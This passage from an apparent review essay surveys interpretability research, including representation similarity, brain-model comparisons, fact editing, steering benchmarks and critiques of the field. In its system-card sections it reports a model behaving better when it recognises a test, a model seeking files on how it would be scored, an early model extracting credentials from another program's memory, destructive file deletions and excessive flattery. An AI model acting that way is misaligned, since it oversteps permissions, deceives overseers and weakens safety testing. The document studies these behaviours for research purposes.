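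The models were also more alike on the problems most of them failed (0.897) than on those most of them solved (0.830). One would expect the opposite if success came from sharing an accurate picture of the world. Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to solve a math problem. Networks with random parameters were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity may come from the design of transformers.

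Usama and Chang computed these scores with the standard CKA formula on groups of about 200 problems, with activations of more than a thousand numbers. Chance similarity is high under those conditions, so a high score such as 0.875 is hard to interpret. The gap between earlier and later layers is large enough that it probably isn't an accident, but the later layers might differ simply because they prepare the next token and the models divide text into different sets of tokens.

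The evidence so far supports the modest claim that capable networks group the things people photograph and describe into similar broad categories. A law about minds would also have to cover reasoning, and comparisons of reasoning give it much less support.

### What children hear and what models read

Linguists have long argued about what a child must know at birth to learn a language. An English speaker turns "The man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, which gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" Moving the first "is" would give the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?" In a short sentence such as "The man is happy", a rule that moves the first "is" and a rule that moves the main clause's "is" give the same question. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to choose between such rules, yet reliably learn the right one,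 so they must be born with constraints that favour rules about phrases over rules about word order. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

A language model begins with random parameters and no grammar, so its success looks like a counterexample to the claim that learning a language requires innate grammar. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued more moderately in 2025 that the models can help linguists understand how language is structured, processed and learned.

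The models' success weakens the strongest version of Chomsky's claim, that nothing could learn such rules from examples without innate grammar. It is much weaker evidence about children, who hear millions of words where a large model reads trillions, and so might still need innate help. Carchidi, in *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, therefore rejects the idea that language models are an "existence proof" about how children learn. He argues that even if a model does acquire language, someone still has to explain why matching a child's output would explain how the child learns. He also faults Chomsky's side for failing to say what computational models are useful for.

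Comparing language models with people is difficult partly because training a model might correspond to an infant's learning, to the evolution of human language ability, or to some of each, as *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) points out. If training has to stand in for evolution as well, the large quantity of text is less of a problem for the comparison, but a model's success then reveals little about what children are born with. The paper doesn't regard language models as detailed models of human processing, but it argues that psycholinguists should use them anyway, partly because no animal has language that could be studied in the way neuroscientists study vision in monkeys.

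### Languages that no one could speak

A better test is to look at what the models fail to learn. Suppose a language negated sentences by inserting a word after the third word, whatever that word was. Linguists who follow Chomsky think no human language has such a rule, because grammar works on phrases rather than by counting words. If models learned counting rules as easily as real grammar, their success with English would be little evidence about the constraints on human language. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained models on English and on impossible variants of it, and reported that the models learned English better. Futrell and Mahowald took this as evidence that the models' built-in preferences align with the structure of language.

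Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reply that the result doesn't show this. They draw on a critique by Jeffrey Bowers and point out that the models did worst on text whose words had been shuffled at random within sentences. Such text has no rules to learn, so it isn't a language. For the variants that did have rules, the differences were small or absent, and Bowers thought the variants' general complexity could explain them. Two other studies found that models do about as well on English written backwards as on ordinary English.

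The criticism of the shuffled text is convincing, because any learner would find random order hard. The backward text is weaker evidence than Bolhuis and colleagues suggest. Reversing a sentence keeps the words of each phrase together and the phrases nested the same way, so a learner that looked only for nested phrases could do equally well in both directions. They define an impossible language as one whose rules depend on word order instead of phrases, and reversed English doesn't clearly fit that definition. Languages that require counting are a better test of their view.

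They also cite brain scans of people who learned rules of both kinds. A network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, was inhibited only for the impossible rules. Their other arguments vary in strength. Children go through stages of producing structures that adults don't use, and training a model on text has no obvious equivalent. The comparison of a 20-watt brain with a 70-megawatt data centre is less relevant, because that data centre runs 100,000 processors at once and the electricity a system uses doesn't determine what grammar it has learned.

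Bolhuis and colleagues go further and say that language models don't form the structures that determine meaning. This is a claim about the models' internals, but they don't examine any activations. Probes have recovered much of the syntax tree from BERT, though trees that are easier to recover aren't associated with better grammar. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, describe experiments with sentences like "The cat that chased the dog ___ sleeping". When researchers shifted the activation at "cat" towards the plural, the prediction changed from "is" to "are". A model that relied only on word order would have taken the number from the nearest noun, "dog", and still predicted "is".

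| Argument | Evidence behind it | Does it look inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar is learnable without innate rules | Models write grammatical text | No |
| Models prefer possible languages | English is easier to learn than its variants | No |
| Models treat possible and impossible languages alike | Backward English is as easy as English | No |
| People treat them differently | Brain scans | No, only inside people |
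| Models lack structures that determine meaning | A theory of human language | No |
| Models use the number of the right noun | Altering the activation at "cat" changes the verb | Yes |

The public debate over Chomsky has mostly been about models' behaviour, and evidence from their internals could make it more precise. For a language with a counting rule, researchers could check whether a model processes the rule with the same components it uses for real grammar. They can't tell this from a good score, just as they couldn't tell from correct sums whether a network used circles or memorised answers.

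Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, worry that scientists take a risk when they use a system they can't see into as a scientific model. They conclude that language models "hardly offer any explanations for language". That criticism is fair when an argument relies only on how well a model uses language. It applies less to the attention heads that track the roles of words in a pattern, because researchers have proposed a mechanism there that psychologists could look for in people.

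### Predicting a brain from a model

To compare models with brains directly, researchers scan volunteers while they listen to a story, and run the same words through a language model. They then fit a separate linear map from the model's activation h to the response at each point in the brain:

predicted response = w · h + b

Researchers fit w and b on part of the brain recording and test the predictions on the rest. The method is a probe whose labels are measurements of a person's brain activity.

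Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers often divide the variance that a model explains by the most that any model could explain. If repeated recordings show that only 10% of the variance at some point in the brain is predictable, and the model explains 9%, it scores 90%. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best transformers explained nearly 100% of the explainable variance in some recordings of people reading sentences. This score covers only the part of the signal that the recording captures reliably, so it doesn't show that the model contains almost everything the brain does with a sentence.

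Much of the match between language models and brain activity may also have simpler causes. Blood flow changes slowly, so the scanner's readings for neighbouring sentences resemble each other. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, a map from model to brain activity can score well just because a test sentence came from the same passage as a training sentence. In a 2024 reanalysis, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues found that a feature recording only this closeness in time did better than the language models on such splits. They also found that sentence length and position explained the fit of a model with random parameters.

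The size of the models adds another problem. A map from a model's activations to brain recordings can have thousands of weights, enough to fit almost anything. Gröger and colleagues cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and others showing that such fits can inflate the scores and fail to identify the models that really resemble a brain. Researchers also often report only the best layer's score, so a deeper model has more chances to match by luck. Models and brains may still have something in common, but the raw score is poor evidence of it until researchers subtract what sentence length, timing and random networks can already predict.

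A more informative design compares different languages. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) used three versions of BERT, each trained on only English, Chinese or French, and recordings of people who heard the same story in one of the three languages. The models' representations had a similar structure. Maps fitted to speakers of one language could also predict the brain responses of speakers of another. The sounds and spellings of words can't explain that, so the maps seem to capture something about meaning. Long sentences may stay long in translation, so sentence length needs a control here too.

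Others have used brains to test the platonic hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if larger size and better training push models towards an ideal representation of reality, and brains share that representation, each of these factors should also improve the fit to brain recordings. But a larger model could also fit better because it has more numbers to fit with, so even a clear improvement with size would not confirm the hypothesis.

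A good fit between a model's activations and the brain's responses shows that the two contain related information. It doesn't show that the model and the brain compute that information in the same way, just as a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses what the probe found. The comparison of Claude's J-space with a global workspace provides a different kind of evidence, because it concerns what a system does with information, and researchers tested it by changing the model.

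### Whose intelligence is it?

Models may resemble people simply because people wrote the text the models learned from. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes them as mathematical models of how tokens are distributed in a vast body of human writing. An infant learns language by interacting with a community and a shared world, which a language model does not do. On this view, the map of the world found inside Llama 2 reflects how much people have written about where places are.

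Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, make a fuller argument from the sociology of science. In a 2014 study, gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a paper from the fringes of their field. They relied largely on tacit knowledge, built up in conversation among specialists and most of it never written down. A model trained on written text has no access to such conversations, so Collins and Thorne expect it to be unreliable where knowledge is still forming.

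Collins and Thorne's main example is a puzzle about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. Switching then wins two times out of three. The puzzle is so famous that a small change to it can lead a model to the wrong answer. If the doors are made of glass, the contestant can see the car and should just pick it, but a model may still repeat the usual advice to switch. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, because the established writing on a topic overrides the details of the question.

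ChatGPT failed one such variant in 2023, and models solved it about a year later. Collins and Thorne credit the change to new human writing about the variant, or to corrections people made by hand, and say the models' reasoning had not improved. They then invented a new variant, on which a panel of models and a panel of people gave very different answers. They expect later models to match people on this one too, for the same reasons. They write, "The 'intelligence', we argue, is in the humans not the LLMs."

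The explanation is plausible for any one puzzle, but it is hard to test as a general claim, because a model's failure counts as evidence that it can't reason and a later success counts as evidence that people wrote down the answer. To test it, researchers would need to give older and newer models variants of the puzzles that have been kept unpublished. If the newer models solved more of these, human writing about the puzzles couldn't be the reason.

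Some networks have learned without any human writing, which is the strongest evidence that a model's intelligence doesn't all come from the text it was trained on. One version of Othello-GPT formed an internal representation of the board after training on random legal moves, which reflect no player's skill. The modular addition network learned its circular method from only sums and their answers. Both networks were tiny and had narrow tasks, so these results don't settle whether the same is true of chatbots.

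Similarly, when Claude, a commercial model, added 36 and 59, it explained its answer with the method taught in schools, but its attribution graph showed that it had used a different one, which it had apparently not copied from people. Collins and Thorne are right that human writing supplies most of these models' knowledge, including much of what makes them sound intelligent, but some of the procedures that turn this material into answers seem to come from training instead.

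## Tests of understanding by prediction, editing and discovery

If training gives a model procedures that nobody taught it, researchers who understand one should be able to predict what a change to the network will do, correct a fact stored in it, or learn something new from it. Their results have to be compared with those of simpler methods, because anyone can change what a model does by rewording the prompt, and developers can train it further.

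### Editing a fact

The noise experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues ran in 2022 pointed to the early-middle feed-forward layers as the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They used this result to design an editing method, ROME, which changes one table of parameters, W, in one feed-forward layer:

new W = W + u·vᵀ

For an input vector x, the new table gives the old output plus u multiplied by the dot product v · x. ROME chooses v to make this dot product large when x represents the subject of the edit and small otherwise, and chooses u to push the model towards the new answer. An edit might make the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden without changing where it places other universities.

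The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored where the experiments had found them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise on the subject lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the original activations around some layer brought it back to 0.46, the tracing effect there would be about 0.5. They then edited the same fact at that layer and measured the share of the possible gain that the edit achieved:

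rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer, so an edit that raises it from 0.01 to 0.80 scores about 0.80.

If tracing finds the place to edit, ROME's edits should succeed more where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

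That last comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

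Researchers have suggested that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. If so, they can change a model's answer by editing a layer other than the ones that tracing shows carry the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that they have found where the fact is stored.

In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing a fact in a model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. For example, a model edited to place the university in Sweden should stop saying that the university is in the same country as Barcelona. The editing methods didn't make such changes consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

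A 2024 study by Phillip Guo and colleagues was more encouraging. They edited the components that look up what the model knows about a subject, rather than components chosen by their effect on the output. Their edits held up better when the question came in a different format, and the model had more difficulty relearning the removed facts. Knowing what a component does may help with editing, even if knowing only that it affects the output does not.

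### Pushing activations in a chosen direction

Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the activations while the model runs. In its simplest form, it adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by a strength α, to an activation h:

h′ = h + αw

In the earlier example with cats and happiness, the activation was (5, 3). Adding 2 × (1, 0), where (1, 0) is the cat vector, gives (7, 3), which raises the cat strength from 2 to 4 and leaves happiness at 3. Adding 2 × (1, −1), the direction used to detect cats, gives (7, 1), which raises the cat strength to 6 but lowers happiness to 1. A direction that is good for detecting a concept can therefore be bad for steering.

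The best-known demonstration came in 2024, when Anthropic amplified Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature. Claude normally says it has no physical form, but with the feature amplified it said it was the bridge. The change clearly affected the output, but a prompt telling Claude to play the part of a bridge might have done the same.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in *AxBench*. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and tried to make the models include each concept in replies to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives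 0. They also measured how well the methods detect concepts, using AUROC.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a change to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Trains all the parameters | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the parameters | – | 0.615 |
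| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Uses the probe's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the models best, even though Wu and colleagues tested the steering methods at 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best. Stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but steered worst of the methods in the table, which fits the difference between detecting a concept, such as cats, and adding it.

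The comparison was somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. Language models had labelled the features automatically, and these labels often describe particular words and miss broader concepts, so some features may have scored low because they were mislabelled. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Even the higher detection score is unimpressive, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

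In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal. With a better procedure for selecting and labelling features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's performance. But LoRA was well behind prompting in the original comparison, and the new procedure needs labelled examples, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

Later in 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and others trained steering directions on preferences between replies, which substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. When used to keep a concept out of replies, their steering also resisted jailbreak prompts that got around a written instruction. Steering may be better than prompting for this task because a user's prompt can't change the steering direction.

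Steering can make a model worse at other tasks, though. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even for harmless questions with no apparent connection to refusal.

### Measuring awareness of being tested

AxBench measures how well a method makes a model mention a given concept. Developers also want to know what a model represents but doesn't write, and prompting is less suited to this. For example, if a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Telling the model that it isn't being tested may make it more likely to treat the situation as a test.

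Methods for looking inside models have therefore become part of system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) included tools from mechanistic interpretability for the first time. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used a steering vector to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated and then observed how it behaved.

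Anthropic measured this awareness on a larger scale in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers removed test conversations that mentioned evaluation, then used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, on the activation just before each of Mythos's replies. Another model checked each description for signs of suspecting a test, such as a reference to a simulated safety evaluation. It found such signs for 7.6% of replies, most of which didn't mention the suspicion, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. About 29% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness. In a sample of real coding sessions inside the company, the rate was seven in about 2,700 replies.

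The 29% figure is quite uncertain. The researchers also built a probe from the difference in average activation between prompts that announced a test and otherwise similar prompts that didn't mention one. They call the probe "somewhat noisy", and it agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The verbalizer can also invent details. One scenario cast Mythos as a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace whose user wanted enriched uranium. The verbalizer might infer a test from such a contrived story even if Mythos hadn't represented it as one. The low rate in coding sessions doesn't rule this out, because those sessions rarely resemble such stories, and the researchers acknowledge that false detections could be more common in high-stakes conversations.

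Researchers got better evidence by intervening on an earlier version of the model. They suppressed three directions related to being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The model then mentioned evaluation less and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating more with users who wanted to do harm. Suppressing random directions had smaller effects or none. The test results were therefore probably too favourable, but not by much, because the model still misbehaved less than its predecessors with the three directions suppressed.

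Anthropic also used features to monitor training. It listed concepts such as deception and cheating, found matching features in a sparse autoencoder, and flagged transcripts in which one was unusually active. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while Mythos searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored. This seems a sound use of an imperfect method, because people can check a flagged transcript by reading it, though they can't tell from the flagged transcripts how much misbehaviour the features missed.

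Researchers can estimate what such methods miss by planting a problem and having others look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much access to the internals helped the others.

### What a feature's name leaves out

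The Mythos card also gives an example of how a feature's name can mislead. An early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but lacked the credentials to sign. When the user objected that it had managed this before, the model searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature the researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during this.

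The feature's name suggests two predictions. If the feature drives risky behaviour, amplifying it should make the model search harder. If it works as an alarm that restrains the model, suppressing it should make the model more aggressive. The researchers replayed the episode with the feature amplified and suppressed, and both predictions were wrong.

| Change to the feature | Search for credentials | What the model did |
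|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Less | Worked on the task by ordinary means |
| Amplified | Less | Called the task unsafe and refused |

In some other episodes, a moderate increase made the bad action more common, and a larger one led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents the risky action, which makes the model more likely to consider it, but also carries a negative connotation, which can trigger refusal if it is strong enough. In the card, Anthropic supports this by noting that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative. But even the closest three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

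Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, so the name describes when the feature is active but not what later layers do with it. Even a steering experiment at a single strength would have been misleading here, because suppression alone would have suggested that the feature promotes the search, and strong amplification alone that it prevents the search.

In one experiment on emotion directions, researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue each one many times. Adding directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, while adding frustration or paranoia made them rarer. With the positive directions added, the model stopped to reason less often before acting, which probably explains the effect. In unaltered sessions, positive directions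 were also more active on average before destructive actions than before harmless ones.

These experiments identified influences on the behaviour but didn't explain how training had produced it. When the researchers tried to trace changes during training to particular features, they found no clear pattern. Searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands worked better in some cases, because it turned up examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, the company also detected and fixed the problem without analysing the model's internals, as far as the public knows (Potts, 2025, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*).

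### Learning something new from a network

Discovery is a harder test, because researchers can't check an answer against what they already know. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were uncommon in human games.

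Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first ones. This is striking because players this strong have little left to learn from ordinary instruction. Earlier tests had also shown that a weaker network could learn the concepts. But four people are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice, and nobody put the concepts into words. The grandmasters may have learned to predict AlphaZero's moves without understanding why they work.

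In biology, researchers can check what they find in a network against databases or experiments. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. Many features matched structures biologists had already catalogued. One was also active on a protein whose database entry lacked the corresponding label, and a second database confirmed that the structure was there. This was a prediction about something outside the network, though the structure was already known.

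In 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues trained networks to predict which chemicals stop the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and used them to screen about 12 million compounds. For the promising ones, they searched for the part of the molecule that was enough to produce the prediction. They tested 283 compounds and found a new structural class of antibiotics. One antibiotic in this class reduced infections in mice, including infections with drug-resistant bacteria. This is the strongest validation of the three, but the researchers got their explanations by changing the networks' inputs, not by examining their activations.

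Extracting knowledge works only if the network has learned it, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that, as Vafa and colleagues found with planetary orbits.

Studying networks can also teach researchers how to build better ones. Potts, who worked on AxBench, credits the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. He also says that careful study of what transformers had learned led to better ways of representing word order in them, which helped make today's long prompts possible. However, he counts informal analysis as interpretability, and by that broad definition almost any improvement that began with looking closely at a network is a success for the field.

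## Why progress is said to have stalled, and the replies

Better state space models and better ways of representing word order are a small return on more than ten years of work, and some critics see even less. The fullest case that the effort has failed is Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They called the returns "roughly nonexistent" and wanted the field to get fewer resources.

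Their evidence is a list of methods, ending with sparse autoencoders, that caused excitement and then disappointed. Feature visualisations, introduced in 2015, showed what activates a neuron in an image classifier, but the pictures were often too strange to match to any concept. Saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an input affect a network's output, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. In 2021 researchers found that a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence responded most strongly to other kinds in a different dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

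The list is less damaging than it looks. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from saliency maps, so their failure is weak evidence against it. The Chinchilla result was incomplete rather than false. The list also leaves out findings that have held up, such as induction heads, which still mattered in the models researchers tested in 2025. The complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. Even Potts, who defends the field, says he doesn't have a success story in AI safety.

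The other well-known claim of a stall came from inside the field. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced their basic research on sparse autoencoders after ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than the autoencoders did. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that July that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By December the team had adopted what Nanda calls pragmatic interpretability (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Nanda thinks that progress toward complete understanding has stalled but that the field has already produced useful things, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott think it has produced almost nothing.

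### Whether a large model has a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the goal was mistaken from the start. A language model is a complex system, with huge numbers of parts that affect one another weakly, and scientists don't usually explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, don't track every molecule of air. People can't fully explain their own decisions either, such as why they chose one parking space over the one next to it.

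They also argue from size. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a text that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary might cover typical cases, but it would leave out the rare ones, which are often the most dangerous.

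Potts replies that biologists aren't discouraged, and that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But biologists explain an organism in shelves of textbooks, not a paragraph, and look up the part they need. A model might likewise have a long explanation in which researchers can find short answers to particular questions. The size argument rules out a paragraph that could replace the model, but most researchers want less than that.

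The objection has more force against guarantees. A commenter on Leo Gao's defence of complete understanding, discussed below, points out that to answer a question about a model with certainty, a person must also show that nothing elsewhere in the model would change the answer, which requires knowing about the whole model. Components that compensate for damage make this hard in practice as well as in theory. The objection therefore rules out a promise that Claude will never deceive anyone, but not an explanation of how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin.

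The complexity argument hardly affects probing, because a probe reads one property and doesn't explain the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a similar alternative, representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. They note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation matters more than any single part. But Barez and colleagues report that steering models by strengthening or suppressing patterns often works less well on tasks somewhat different from those used to extract the steering vectors, and prompting beat steering in the AxBench comparison.

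Two results from 2026 bear on the argument. The Jacobian lens replaces all the remaining layers of a model with one fixed table, and swapping the concepts it finds can still change the model's answers. So a rough description at a higher level can be useful, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect, though the team behind the lens also traces circuits. If the audit of neurons in Nick Cammarata's essay holds up, it would show that the parts are simpler than researchers thought, but not that their combined behaviour is simple.

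### Weak results that survive too long

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a 6502 microprocessor, an old chip that engineers understand completely. The tools produced plausible findings that missed how the chip works. Jonas and Kording could tell because they had the chip's design. Nobody has the design of a language model, so a similar mistake can go unnoticed for years.

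Interpretability researchers can mistake a good story for a good result. Bad ideas are easier to catch in work on making models more capable, where they usually lower a benchmark score. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post by researchers who wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed, describes how promising results repeatedly misled them. Each time they tried hard to find a strong, simpler method to compare with, the sparse autoencoders' advantage disappeared.

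Some figures suggest the problem is widespread. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. They also surveyed 34 people who had used such methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good, and eight had either not tested whether explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. Still, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful.

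These figures cover a much wider field than the study of language models' internals, and almost half the papers involved computer vision. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they mainly criticise methods that promise to help users, not research that aims at scientific understanding. But scientists need to be able to check explanations as much as users do.

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replies that the field has ways to measure progress. To test explanations of features, researchers can write down when each feature should be active, replace the real activations with ones simulated from these descriptions, and see how much worse the model gets. To test explanations of circuits, they can use causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Every method currently scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these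 tests. Gao sees this as good news, because researchers can start with weaker tests and gradually make them harder. But a paper that uses a stricter test may report a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, so few people want to write one. He thinks the field has to learn to reward rigour.

Barez and colleagues propose five standards that every method should meet.

| Standard | Question | One way to measure it |
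|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of the parts? | Compare the scores with the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts explain? | Count the inputs on which changing the parts matters |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat with new random seeds or reworded prompts |
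| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove the parts, or keep only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | See whether people predict the model better with it |

Two of the formulas for causal validity are

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts / normal performance)

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and control behaviours

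For example, switching off one of the belief heads that the Mechanist agents found lowered accuracy on what James believes from 0.86 to 0.34, and on the facts from 0.78 to 0.71. The head's necessity is 1 − 0.34/0.86, or 0.60. The two drops are 0.52 and 0.07, so its specificity is 0.52/(0.52 + 0.07), or 0.88. But the head might only copy a city from the prompt. If researchers added a copying task as a second control, and switching off the head lowered accuracy there by 0.52 too, its specificity would fall to 0.52/1.11, or 0.47. A high specificity score is therefore informative only if the researchers have tested the right alternative.

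Barez and colleagues accept that their metrics aren't the only reasonable ones, that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that applying all five standards takes a lot of resources. The field now has shared benchmarks, including MIB (2025), which provides standard tasks for testing circuits and causal variables, and others that cover features and steering. Barez and colleagues still rank evaluation, together with safety benchmarks, as the field's most pressing open problem.

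Ground truth, meaning certain knowledge of which algorithm a network uses, is harder to supply than a benchmark. If researchers train a network in a realistic way, they can't be sure which algorithm it learned. If they force it to learn a particular one, it may no longer resemble the models people care about. Small networks trained on mathematical tasks avoid some of this problem, but the first explanation of them can still turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn group operations, such as modular addition. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and proposed a framework that included them. Two years is a long time to correct an explanation of tiny networks, but corrections like these are a normal part of science.

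The lack of ground truth affects the whole field, but it affects probing more narrowly because researchers can at least check a probe's predictions about the text against labels.

### Human words for what a network computes

Another explanation for the slow progress is that researchers look for human concepts in systems that may not use them. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest this as one reason for the trouble with sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues say that naming a feature a "borzoi detector", for example, reflects a human choice, perhaps a subjective one. Citing John Hewitt and others (2025), they warn that an explanation can be intuitive and fit everything researchers observe without fully representing the computation.

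Human concepts can mislead researchers about what a network represents, and Othello-GPT is the clearest case. Linear probes for black and white discs failed, and researchers drew the wrong conclusion because the network represented discs as "mine" and "yours". In Claude Mythos Preview, two predictions based on the name of the "unsafe and risky code" feature also turned out to be wrong.

This argument is a particular problem for probing, because a researcher has to choose the labels before she starts. If the probe fails, she can't tell whether the model lacks the information or she chose the wrong labels. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they find directions first, and the directions are named afterwards, though the names can still be wrong. The Jacobian lens doesn't avoid it, because each of its directions corresponds to a particular token from the start.

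But people can change their vocabulary. Once researchers relabelled the Othello discs, a linear probe could read the board. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions got better at choosing its moves, although nobody had put the concepts into words. People can learn an unfamiliar concept as long as they can test their understanding by making predictions.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the question about the spider's legs, an ordinary English word fitted an unspoken step of the computation quite well, perhaps because the model learned from human writing. But the Jacobian lens misses most of what the activations represent, and much of that may have no good names. Models that describe activations in sentences don't clearly solve this. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which such models often seemed to reconstruct the original text and guess an explanation from it. An explanation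 made that way uses human vocabulary without drawing much on the activation.

### Models that change before anyone has explained them

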